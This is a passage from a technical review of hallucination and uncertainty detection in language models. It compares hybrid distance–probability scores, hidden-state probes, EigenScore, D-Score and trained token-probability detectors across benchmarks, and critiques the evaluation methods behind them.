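The hybrid comes from earlier work on classifiers. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) attributes mistakes to two sources. Some inputs are unlike the training data, and a distance can detect them. Others are familiar but ambiguous, such as a comment that some readers find toxic and others don't. Ambiguous inputs lie near the boundary between classes, where the class probabilities are close together, but they can also be near the centre of the training data. A distance is therefore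 a poor guide to errors among familiar inputs, and most of the LM-Polygraph tests use familiar inputs.

The method converts both scores to ranks, because a Mahalanobis distance of 4,000 and a probability of 0.8 have no common scale. Let $U_d$ be the distance score, $U_p$ the uncertainty from the probabilities, and $R$ an example's rank in a validation set, with higher ranks for greater uncertainty. The hybrid score is

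$$U = \begin{cases} R(U_p)\ \text{among familiar examples} & \text{if familiar and clear,}\\ R(U_p)\ \text{among all examples} & \text{if familiar and ambiguous,}\\ (1-\alpha)R(U_d)+\alpha R(U_p)\ \text{among all examples} & \text{if unfamiliar.}\end{cases}$$

An input is familiar if its distance is below one threshold, and a familiar input is ambiguous if $U_p$ exceeds a second threshold. Validation data determine both thresholds and the weight $\alpha$.

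Suppose the validation set has 100 examples, of which 40 are familiar, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A clear, familiar input that ranks 12th among those 40 gets a score of 12. An ambiguous, familiar input that ranks 95th among all 100 gets 95, no matter how small its distance is. An unfamiliar input with a distance rank of 90 and a probability rank of 20 gets 55. The score still uses the probabilities for unfamiliar inputs because a model can often handle text unlike its training data.

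The 2023 experiments used BERT and ELECTRA classifiers with 110 million parameters. The table gives ELECTRA's area under the risk–coverage curve, which measures mistakes among the predictions the system keeps. Lower values are better, and they are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Top class probability | Mahalanobis | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxic comments) | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
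| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 433 | 436 | 383 |
| Amazon (reviews) | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

The hybrid's success came almost entirely from the distance on toxic comments and from the probabilities on reviews. The hybrid was clearly better than either score alone only on newsgroup posts, which suggests that the two scores detected different mistakes there.

Language models show the same variation. In LM-Polygraph, a hybrid with Mahalanobis distance had a PRR within 0.01 of perplexity's on CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU for both Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B, so the distance added almost nothing. On GSM8k, the one dataset where distance was informative by itself, the hybrid's PRR was 0.50 with Stable LM and 0.48 with Mistral, compared with 0.43 and 0.31 for perplexity. MSP alone reached 0.47 with Mistral, so only the Stable LM result is a substantial gain over the best simple baseline.

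The 2025 version combines MSP with the regression on token distances. On CoQA, its PRR matched MSP's to three decimal places, which suggests that the distances had little influence after tuning. On XSum, where MSP was worse than random, the combination did about as well as the distances alone. It beat both MSP and the distance regression on SciQ, but on TriviaQA it lowered MSP's PRR from 0.687 to 0.646.

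These tests mostly draw the reference answers and the test questions from the same dataset, so there are few unfamiliar inputs for a distance to detect. Ren and colleagues also tested selective generation on inputs from other sources, using encoder-decoder models. Perplexity alone ranked outputs reasonably well for familiar inputs, but combining it with a distance worked much better when the inputs shifted. A system that receives both kinds of input may therefore gain more from combining the two measures than the single-dataset results suggest.

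## How are hallucinations scored from final hidden states?

Hallucination scores from hidden states come either from a probe trained on labelled answers or from a measure of how widely the hidden states spread, which requires no labels. The spread-based scores rest on the assumption that hidden states vary more when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Most methods of both kinds need only one pass through the model, but EigenScore, a spread-based score, needs several sampled answers to the same question. Many of the methods read a middle layer, or whichever layer performs best, instead of the last one.

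### Training a probe

A logistic probe turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability of hallucination:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w^\top h + b).$$

In the earlier example with two means, correct answers had mean (0, 0), wrong answers had mean (1, 0), and both had the identity covariance. If both groups are Gaussian and equally common, the ideal probe has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -0.5$. The probability it gives that an answer is wrong is 0.82 at (2, 0), 0.08 at (−2, 0) and 0.38 at (0, 3).

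In practice, training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 - C\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a correct one. The first term keeps the weights small, and a smaller $C$ makes this penalty stronger. The penalty matters because a hidden state often has more entries than there are labelled answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) describes probes for every layer, using the last answer token and 400 answers per model and dataset. With 4,096 weights and no penalty, a probe can generally separate 400 training answers perfectly even if their labels are random, so only its performance on held-out answers means anything. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses a strong penalty, with $C = 0.001$, although it has 7,227 trivia questions.

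What the probe learns depends on where its labels come from. There are four common sources:

- Researchers grade the model's own answers against reference answers, usually with an automatic measure of overlap or meaning.
- They sample many answers to a question and record the share that are right. This label describes the question, not any one answer.
- They cut off an existing text, let the model continue it, and compare the continuation with the original.
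- They use a dataset that supplies both right and wrong responses. The model reads these responses but doesn't write them.

### Predicting failure from the question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "known" and 10 labelled "unknown", so the ideal prediction was 0.67. An added output head computed P(IK) at the last token of the question. They fine-tuned the models for this task rather than training a probe on a frozen model.

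After training on trivia alone, P(IK) helped distinguish the maths, code and story-completion questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated on these tasks. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source document, although the training questions included no documents.

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) describes a version for frozen models. A small network reads the hidden state at layer 24 and predicts whether the model's most likely answer will be true. According to the paper, late layers before the last one work best.

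In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) also used only the question, but covered 15 types of task, from translation to dialogue. They trained a small network on Llama 2 7B's hidden state at the question's last token. A response counted as faithful if a language-inference model classified it as supported by the reference or context, and if its word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) and its score on QuestEval, an automatic measure of faithfulness, were both above the median. A response that failed all three tests counted as hallucinated.

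The average accuracy was 84.3%, with 74.2% on dialogue, 76.9% on translation and 96.0% on converting numbers. Deeper layers worked best. But responses that pass some tests and fail others get no label, so the accuracy applies only to fairly clear cases.

The network also transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on question answering, it was 73.3% accurate on unseen question-answering tasks and 65.1% accurate on translation. When trained on translation, it was only 37.5% accurate on question answering.

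A question-based score may reflect the question's general difficulty rather than whether this particular model can answer it. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern and compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Similarly, Ji and colleagues predicted Llama 2's hallucinations from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral 7B, and accuracy on four tasks fell by only about 1.5 to 4 percentage points. General difficulty therefore seems to account for much of the signal. Such a score can still be used to decide when a system should decline a question, but it is weak evidence that the model has information about its own limits.

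### Labels from Wikipedia

*Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (Su, Wang et al., 2024) avoids human labelling of the training data. Its method, MIND, cuts off a Wikipedia article just before a named entity and has the model continue the text. If the continuation starts with the right entity, it counts as correct. If the entity does not appear at all, it counts as a hallucination. This rule is easy to apply but crude, because a true continuation can be labelled a hallucination if it mentions a different entity.

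To choose which hidden states to use, Su and colleagues trained small neural networks on 5,000 continuations from Llama 2 13B Chat and tested them on another 5,000.

| Hidden states | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First layer, average over tokens | 0.653 |
| Last layer, average over tokens | 0.699 |
| Average over layers, last token | 0.699 |
| Average over layers and tokens | 0.705 |
| Last layer, last token | 0.712 |
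| Last layer, mean of the last token and the token average | 0.719 |

The hidden state chosen for scoring is the last token's at the last layer. Each accuracy in the comparison has a standard error of about 0.006, so apart from the first layer's poor result, the differences could be mostly noise. The comparison also doesn't include any middle layer on its own.

In the final test, human annotators checked sentences that six models with 6 to 40 billion parameters had written as continuations of Wikipedia articles. MIND's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.43 to 0.52. Simple scores from token probabilities or entropy reached at most about 0.24, and EUBHD, a baseline that combines token probabilities with attention, reached at most 0.32. The best version of SelfCheckGPT, which samples several responses and checks whether they agree, reached 0.31 to 0.41 but took about 300 times as long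 as MIND. MIND had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of text as the test, though not on the same articles.

The paper also reports an "AUC" for each method, which may be the area under the precision–recall curve and does not seem to be AUROC. One entropy baseline has an AUC of 0.70 on GPT-J's sentences, even though its correlation with the labels is −0.03. A random score would have an area of about 0.70 under the precision–recall curve, because 70% of those sentences are correct.

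MIND works much better when it is trained on text written by the model it scores. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the correlation was 0.49 with the model's own continuations and 0.24 when it read continuations written by OPT, another open model. A probe trained on hidden states from text the model only read may therefore not work well on text it generates.

### How complex does a probe need to be?

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that a simple probe is enough to detect hallucinations. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval and FaithDial. The datasets supplied both the factual and hallucinated responses and their labels, which the paper calls the paired-example paradigm. The probes used the last token's hidden state from the best layer for each model and dataset, which was always a middle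 layer.

The mean shift, $\delta$, is the average hidden state of hallucinated responses minus that of factual ones. The table gives AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along $\delta$ only | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant with a shrunken covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic probe without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic probe with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
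| Small neural network | 0.952 |
| Classifier after removing $\delta$ | 0.499 |

The researchers removed each hidden state's component along $\delta$. Detection then fell to chance, which they take as evidence that the mean shift is necessary. However, the same drop would occur with almost any linear signal, because the removal gives both groups the same mean in every direction and leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to use.

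For example, suppose the first entry of $h$ is 0 for factual responses and 1 for hallucinated ones, plus random noise with variance 1, and the second entry is the noise itself. The mean shift is (1, 0). The first entry alone has an AUROC of 0.76, and the second alone has an AUROC of 0.5. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise and gives an AUROC of 1, so perfect detection requires both entries.

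The other directions also helped in the experiment, raising AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952. The linear discriminant is the score from the two-mean calculation, $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, with shrinkage to stabilise $\Sigma$. It achieves about 73% of that gain, so most of the gain comes from correcting for correlations between entries. The neural network differed from the penalised logistic probe by at most 0.002 in all nine combinations, which is better evidence for simplicity.

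The strength of the penalty mattered more than the type of classifier. In instruction-tuned versions of the models, changing $C$ from 1 to 0.001 raised the AUROC of a last-layer logistic probe from 0.889 to 0.921.

Lee and colleagues also built twelve alternatives that are more complicated, such as classifiers that track how hidden states change between layers. The best of the eleven with results on the dataset used for training reached 0.890. The twelfth only aligns one dataset with another, so it has no such result.

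These comparisons probably understate how well the alternatives can perform. One alternative, a penalised logistic probe on three concatenated layers, had an AUROC of 0.870, while the middle layer, one of those three, reached 0.941 alone. Adding layers shouldn't lower the AUROC this much if the penalty suits the larger input, so the alternatives may have needed more tuning. The paper describes them as controlled tests, not as competitors to the best published methods.

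The main limitation is that the models read supplied responses instead of writing their own. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a probe on the supplied responses had an AUROC of 0.943. The mean-shift direction from those responses had an AUROC of 0.477 when applied to 817 of the model's own answers. The mean-shift directions for supplied and generated answers were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.095. The high scores on supplied responses may therefore be weak evidence that these methods can detect a model's own errors, and they could partly reflect differences in how the right and wrong responses were written.

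The direction also varied between datasets. The mean shifts of different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. Lee and colleagues think this means that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. Mistral 7B probes trained on one dataset and adapted to another with 500 labelled examples reached an average AUROC of 0.703, far below the 0.931 of probes trained on the second dataset itself.

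### HARP and the weak directions

HARP also trains on labelled answers, but it uses only the part of the last-layer hidden state $h$ that lies in roughly the weakest 5% of the unembedding matrix's directions. In its tests, 256 directions worked best. The input for each token is $V_R^\top h$, where the columns of $V_R$ are these directions. A two-layer neural network scores every token in the question and answer, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole answer.

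An answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference exceeds 0.7 or if its score on BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, exceeds 0.5. On TriviaQA, HARP had an AUROC of 0.928 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.929 with Llama 3.1 8B. The best baseline scores were 0.853 with Qwen and 0.763 with Llama, but none of the baselines was trained on labelled answers.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the choice of directions mattered by replacing them with random singular directions or with the same number of unprojected hidden-state entries. The table gives the AUROC scores.

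| Input | Qwen, NQ Open | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Llama, NQ Open | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak directions | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Random singular directions | 0.676 | 0.686 | 0.595 | 0.758 |
| Unprojected entries | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.735 |

The weak directions did much better than either alternative, so they appear to hold a useful signal. But Xu's results, described earlier, count against Hu and colleagues' explanation that the unembedding matrix discards this signal. The test also omits the most useful comparison, a well-regularised probe on the full hidden state. The full state contains everything in the projection, so the projection can only help by making the probe easier to train.

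The way the researchers split the questions may also have made detection easier. They call a question "known" if at least one of the model's sampled answers is correct. They trained on 75% of the known questions and tested on the other 25% plus all the unknown ones. The sampled answers to an unknown question are therefore all wrong, so a detector could do well on that part of the test by recognising hard questions without judging the answers.

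### EigenScore and the spread between answers

EigenScore uses no labelled answers for training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, start from the idea that a model that knows an answer will give it consistently, so the hidden states of repeated answers should be close together. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample $K$ answers to the same question. The main experiments use ten.
2. Take one embedding from each answer. The original method uses the last token at the middle layer, not the last layer.
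3. Compute the $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the embeddings.
4. Add a small number $\alpha$ to each diagonal entry and average the logs of the resulting eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$E = \frac1K\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I) = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\log\lambda_i.$$

A higher score means the answers vary more. For a Gaussian, the log-determinant of the covariance equals twice the entropy, apart from a constant. The added $\alpha$, which is 0.001 in the paper, prevents a zero eigenvalue from making the score minus infinity.

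Suppose three answers have embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Their mean is already (0, 0). Taking the dot product of each pair and dividing by the dimension, 2, gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0 & -0.5\\ 0 & 0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding 0.001 to each and taking natural logs gives 0.41, −0.69 and −6.91, and their average, −2.4, is the score. Three identical answers have no spread around their mean, so every eigenvalue is 0.001 after the addition and the score is −6.9.

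If two answers are at (1, 0) and the third is at (0, 1), all the variation is in one direction and the score is −4.7. Moving the third answer ten times as far away raises the score only to −3.2, still below the −2.4 for three different answers. Because the score uses logs, the number of distinct directions affects it more than the distance between answers does.

The published formula differs slightly from this example. It subtracts from each embedding the average of that embedding's own entries, rather than the mean over answers, and it doesn't divide by the dimension. In two dimensions, this removes one of the two directions and gives the three different answers a score of −4.6, slightly below the −4.5 for three copies of (1, 0). With thousands of dimensions, the effect of removing one direction should be negligible.

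Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on four question-answering datasets. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-7B. An answer counts as correct if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference answer's. Lexical similarity measures how much the sampled answers overlap in wording.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
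| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

EigenScore did best on the first three datasets. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, all three methods did about equally well. In Hu and colleagues' later tests with Llama 3.1 8B, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.824 on TyDiQA but only 0.691 on TriviaQA and 0.453 on TruthfulQA. It also did little better than chance on the supplied answers in Lee and colleagues' study.

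The results also depend on the labelling rule. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, relative to the lengths of the texts. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "It is Canberra", the ROUGE-L score is 0.5, so the answer fails a rule that requires more than 0.5. On CoQA, raising the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased EigenScore's AUROC from 0.764 to 0.835 without any change to the method.

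A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets as low a score as one that repeats the right answer. To reduce this overconfidence, Chen and colleagues limit extreme values in the second-to-last layer. They keep a bank of 3,000 recent token embeddings and use it to find cut-offs for the highest and lowest 0.2% of values in each entry of the vector. During generation, they replace any value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself.

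EigenScore uses a middle layer, which comes before the clipped layer, so clipping can affect the score only by changing which tokens the model samples. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC slightly, by 0.006 to 0.012 across four combinations of model and dataset.

### Spread within a single response

Other scores avoid repeated sampling by measuring the spread of token hidden states within one response. LLM-Check, a collection of detection methods from 2024, includes one called the "hidden score". Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe it as the average of the logs of the singular values of the token vectors' covariance matrix at one layer. This is essentially EigenScore with tokens in place of answers. Lu, Liu and colleagues choose the layer using validation data, so it need not be the last.

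*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) puts the token vectors from one layer into a matrix, without subtracting their mean, and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ The D-Score counts the directions whose singular values are at least $\sigma_1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen tolerance. If the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 0.5 and $\tau$ is 4, the cut-off is 2.5 and the D-Score is 3. Doubling every vector would raise the average log singular value but leaves the D-Score unchanged.

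Raimondi and colleagues suggest that when a model reads a false claim, its hidden states represent both the claim and conflicting knowledge, so the states span more directions. They prove that the D-Score rises if the conflicting part is strong enough and perpendicular to the rest. Whether false claims produce such a part is an empirical question. A complex but accurate text could also add directions.

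The tests used FAVA, a dataset of responses with annotated factual errors, and the summaries in RAGTruth. A response counts as hallucinated if annotators marked at least one passage in it. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | FAVA, hidden score | FAVA, D-Score | RAGTruth, hidden score | RAGTruth, D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.541 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.615 |
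| Vicuna 7B | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.519 | 0.602 |

D-Score did better in every comparison, but its AUROC was still modest. The results are probably somewhat optimistic because they use the best-performing layer for each model, chosen without separate data. On FAVA, each of the three baselines based on token probabilities has the same AUROC for Llama 2 7B as for Llama 3 8B, to the last digit, so the comparison with those baselines is unreliable for at least one of the two models.

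To test their explanation that D-Score detects conflicts with the model's knowledge, Raimondi and colleagues prompted each model to judge whether the responses contained hallucinations, then excluded the hallucinated responses it did not flag. D-Score's AUROC on FAVA rose from 0.670 to 0.725 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.639 to 0.655 for Vicuna 7B, but stayed at about 0.63 for Llama 2 7B. These results only partly support the explanation.

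Response length could again explain some of the signal, because a response of $T$ tokens can have at most $T$ nonzero singular values, so longer responses can reach higher D-Scores. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing the score within groups of similar length. Detection is even harder for long reasoning. Lu and colleagues tested detectors on chains of reasoning that averaged more than 1,000 tokens. The best approach was 79% accurate but took days of computation, while alternative methods had AUROCs below 0.55.

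## Do these scores beat the model's own token probabilities?

Probes trained on graded answers often beat simple probability scores on the dataset that supplied their training labels. Part of that gain comes from the labels, because a classifier trained on token probabilities also beats the simple scores. Both the probes and this kind of classifier can lose most of their advantage on new datasets. Distance and spread scores that use no graded answers are usually worse than maximum sequence probability (MSP) at ranking errors.

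### What a fair comparison requires

Every method should score the same answers, preferably ones the model generated itself. MIND's correlation with human labels, for example, fell by half when Llama 2 7B Chat processed another model's text.

The methods also need to be tested against the same labels, because the definition of an error can change which method scores higher. In one of the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, Llama 2 13B wrote long answers, each rated for quality from 0 to 1. When answers below 0.5 counted as errors, MSP had an AUROC of 0.589 and semantic entropy 0.577. With the cut-off at 0.7, semantic entropy had 0.678 and MSP 0.566, although only 26 of the 1,999 answers then counted as correct.

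The baseline should be whichever token-probability score performs best on validation data. MSP and perplexity are computed from the same probabilities but can give opposite results. When Agnimo and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B about things that do not exist, MSP had an AUROC of 0.76 for detecting answers that accepted the false premise, while perplexity had 0.25. If perplexity were the only baseline, almost any method would appear to beat token probabilities on this task.

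A trained probe needs a trained baseline as well. If $A$ is AUROC, the probe's lead over a simple score such as MSP has two parts:

$$A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{MSP}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{trained logit}})}_{\text{hidden states}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{trained logit}} - A_{\text{MSP}})}_{\text{training on labels}}$$

Here "trained logit" is a classifier that learns from the same labels but uses only token probabilities. If it had all the logits, the first part would in principle be zero for a linear probe at one position, because the logits determine the hidden state. In practice, these classifiers use summaries or the highest few probabilities, so the first part also includes any information those leave out.

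Comparisons also need to control for answer length, because a detector can score well by length alone. If 20 of 100 short answers and 80 of 100 long answers are wrong, a detector that only separates long answers from short ones has an AUROC of 0.80 overall but 0.50 within each group. Comparing methods among answers of similar length removes this advantage. A classifier given only the words of the answer is another useful control, because a probe that does no better than this classifier may have learned differences in wording.

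Finally, the test should include datasets that the detector was not trained on. A probe can learn which topics or formats go with errors in its training set, whereas MSP has no trained weights and so can't overfit to one dataset.

Small differences also need a confidence interval. Agnimo and colleagues resample the same responses 1,000 times, compute the AUROC of both scores on each sample, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

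### Scores that need no graded answers

Agnimo and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of these scores. They tested 46 estimators on four tasks with three older models, Mistral 7B Instruct and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2:

- RAGTruth tests whether responses stay faithful to supplied documents.
- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions without documents.
- LongWiki asks for long answers. Its quality score combines the share of claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, up to a target of 32.
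- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, and a response is an error if it does not reject the premise.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models. Claim-conditioned probability, described earlier, considers whether the model's alternative tokens would change the meaning.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
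| MSP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| EigenScore | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

MSP beat Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and EigenScore on every task. The two distances were each among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and robust density estimation was among the five worst in seven.

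MSP was a strong baseline, but no score was reliable everywhere. For a fixed model, the rankings of estimators barely agreed across tasks. The average Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Rankings agreed better across models on the same task, with values from 0.30 to 0.71. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

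The choice of grader mattered less. A Llama model labelled the answers for every task except RAGTruth, and replacing it with a Qwen model left the ranking of the estimators almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.995. The labels could still be wrong, since the two graders agreed on only 72% of Mistral's long answers.

The Mahalanobis score's AUROC of 0.27 on RAGTruth also reflects some signal, since reversing the ranking would give 0.73, better than MSP. The effect of length on averaged vectors, described earlier, may partly explain this. But an operator would need labelled answers to know when to reverse the score, because the right direction can depend on the model. On NonExistentRefusal, the score's AUROC was 0.26 with Mistral 7B and 0.60 with Llama 2 13B.

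The comparison may understate how well distances can work. Agnimo and colleagues averaged "decoder hidden states" over the answer's tokens, using LM-Polygraph's default settings, but do not name the layer. It was probably the last one, which Vashurin and colleagues used in their own tests of LM-Polygraph. Agnimo and colleagues also estimated each reference distribution from about 1,000 training examples, which is too few for vectors with thousands of entries.

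The results for a hybrid score suggest that this was a serious problem. The hybrid converts perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to percentiles among the training examples, then averages the two. Its AUROC matched perplexity's to two decimal places on all four tasks, even though the distance ranked answers very differently. This would happen if nearly every new answer had a larger distance than all the training answers, which tends to occur when the distance is fit on too few examples. These answers would all get the top percentile for distance, which would add the same constant to their hybrid scores.

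### The length check

Agnimo and colleagues controlled for length only on RAGTruth, where they divided each model's responses into five length groups. The other long-form responses hardly varied in length. On LongWiki, for example, more than 99% of Llama 2 13B's responses reached the 256-token limit.

For Mistral 7B, MSP and claim-conditioned probability remained useful within every length group, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75. For both Llama models, the within-group AUROCs fell to about chance or below. MSP's overall AUROC of 0.63 with Llama 2 13B therefore seems to come largely from MSP giving longer responses higher uncertainty.

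Attention Score, which uses each token's attention to itself at the middle layer, behaved differently. With Llama 2 13B, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.77 across the length groups, so it contained information that token count did not. No single rule about length holds for all the estimators, which is a reason to check each one.

### What labels add to token probabilities

None of these scores learns directly from correct and incorrect answers, as a probe does. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, show how much such training can help without hidden states. Their detector, LOS-Net, is a small transformer with about a million parameters. It processes an answer in three steps:

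1. For each generated token, sort the model's next-token probabilities and keep the 1,000 highest.
2. Add the probability of the token that the model chose and that token's rank in the full vocabulary.
3. Read the resulting sequence and output the probability that the answer is wrong.

The researchers also trained classifiers on only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks. The table compares these with the best untrained score, which was usually the mean or minimum of the tokens' probabilities or logits. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, IMDB is the film-review dataset used earlier, and Movies contains questions about film roles. All figures are AUROC, and the middle column gives the better of two trained classifiers.

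| Model and dataset | Best untrained score | Trained on chosen tokens | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B, IMDB | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B, Movies | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, IMDB | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B, Movies | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

On IMDB, training on the chosen tokens' probabilities alone raised AUROC by 0.29 with Mistral and 0.16 with Llama, so these probabilities contained much more information about errors than their mean or minimum did. This training helped little on the other two datasets, except with Mistral on HotpotQA. Adding the rest of the distribution raised AUROC by a further 0.02 to 0.06 in every case.

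Much of a hidden-state probe's 0.10 lead over MSP may therefore come from its labels. The main experiments do not include such a probe, so we can't tell from them whether LOS-Net would match one. Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge that their approach misses predictive information in the hidden states.

LOS-Net sorts the token probabilities, so it loses track of which token each one belongs to. In the earlier three-token example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 and of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 came from different hidden states and favoured different tokens, but they are identical once sorted. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) identifies this limit and proposes GURI, a detector that also uses the identities of the most likely tokens. Many interfaces that return probabilities also return these identities, so using them need not require access to hidden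 states.

### Benchmarks that give away the answer

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compare trained probes directly with trained probability features. They also argue that how common benchmarks are built has inflated many published results. They ran 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model than most of this research uses, and a smaller selection on 11 other open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

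According to the paper, four of its six benchmarks (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A detector can then exploit differences in wording that would not exist in ordinary use.

To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduced a control called TxtEmb, which uses no information from the model. It represents each answer by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and computes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The researchers flag a method's AUROC as a possible artefact if it is within 0.05 of the control's.

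This control is hard to interpret. The published formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so it can't rank the wrong answer in a pair above the correct one. Comparing each answer with the reference could produce such a ranking, but a real detector doesn't have the reference. A classifier trained only on the answers' wording would be a cleaner control.

In a second, more convincing experiment, DRIFT, a probe the researchers designed, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 on answers the model generated. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' result on TruthfulQA, where a direction learned from supplied answers was no better than chance on the model's own answers.

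### The probes that survive

Two probes did consistently well on TruthfulQA and HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields. One was SAPLMA, in a version that applies logistic regression to the last token's hidden state. The other was DRIFT, which works in three steps:

1. Average the hidden states over the response's tokens at four layers, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through the network.
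2. For each of the six pairs of layers, compute the difference between the averages, the length of that difference and the cosine similarity.
3. Train a penalised logistic classifier on the resulting 49,164 numbers.

Neither probe used the last layer. SAPLMA used the layer selected by cross-validation, which was layer 56 of 80 on TruthfulQA. The differences between layers seem unnecessary, because concatenating the hidden states worked about as well.

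Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained another logistic classifier only on statistics of the response's token log-probabilities, such as their mean, minimum, variance and slope. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Score | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability, untrained | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on log-probability statistics | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
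| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| TxtEmb control | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |

On HaluBench, SAPLMA beat the mean log-probability by 0.35. Training on log-probability statistics accounts for 0.20, and using hidden states adds 0.15. On TruthfulQA, the lead was 0.24, with 0.11 from training and 0.13 from hidden states. Hidden states therefore seem to help even when both methods are trained on labels. The 0.15 and 0.13 probably overstate that benefit, though, because the trained baseline uses only a few statistics, which discard most of the distribution that LOS-Net uses. The paper also does not report MSP, and its untrained baseline is a form of perplexity.

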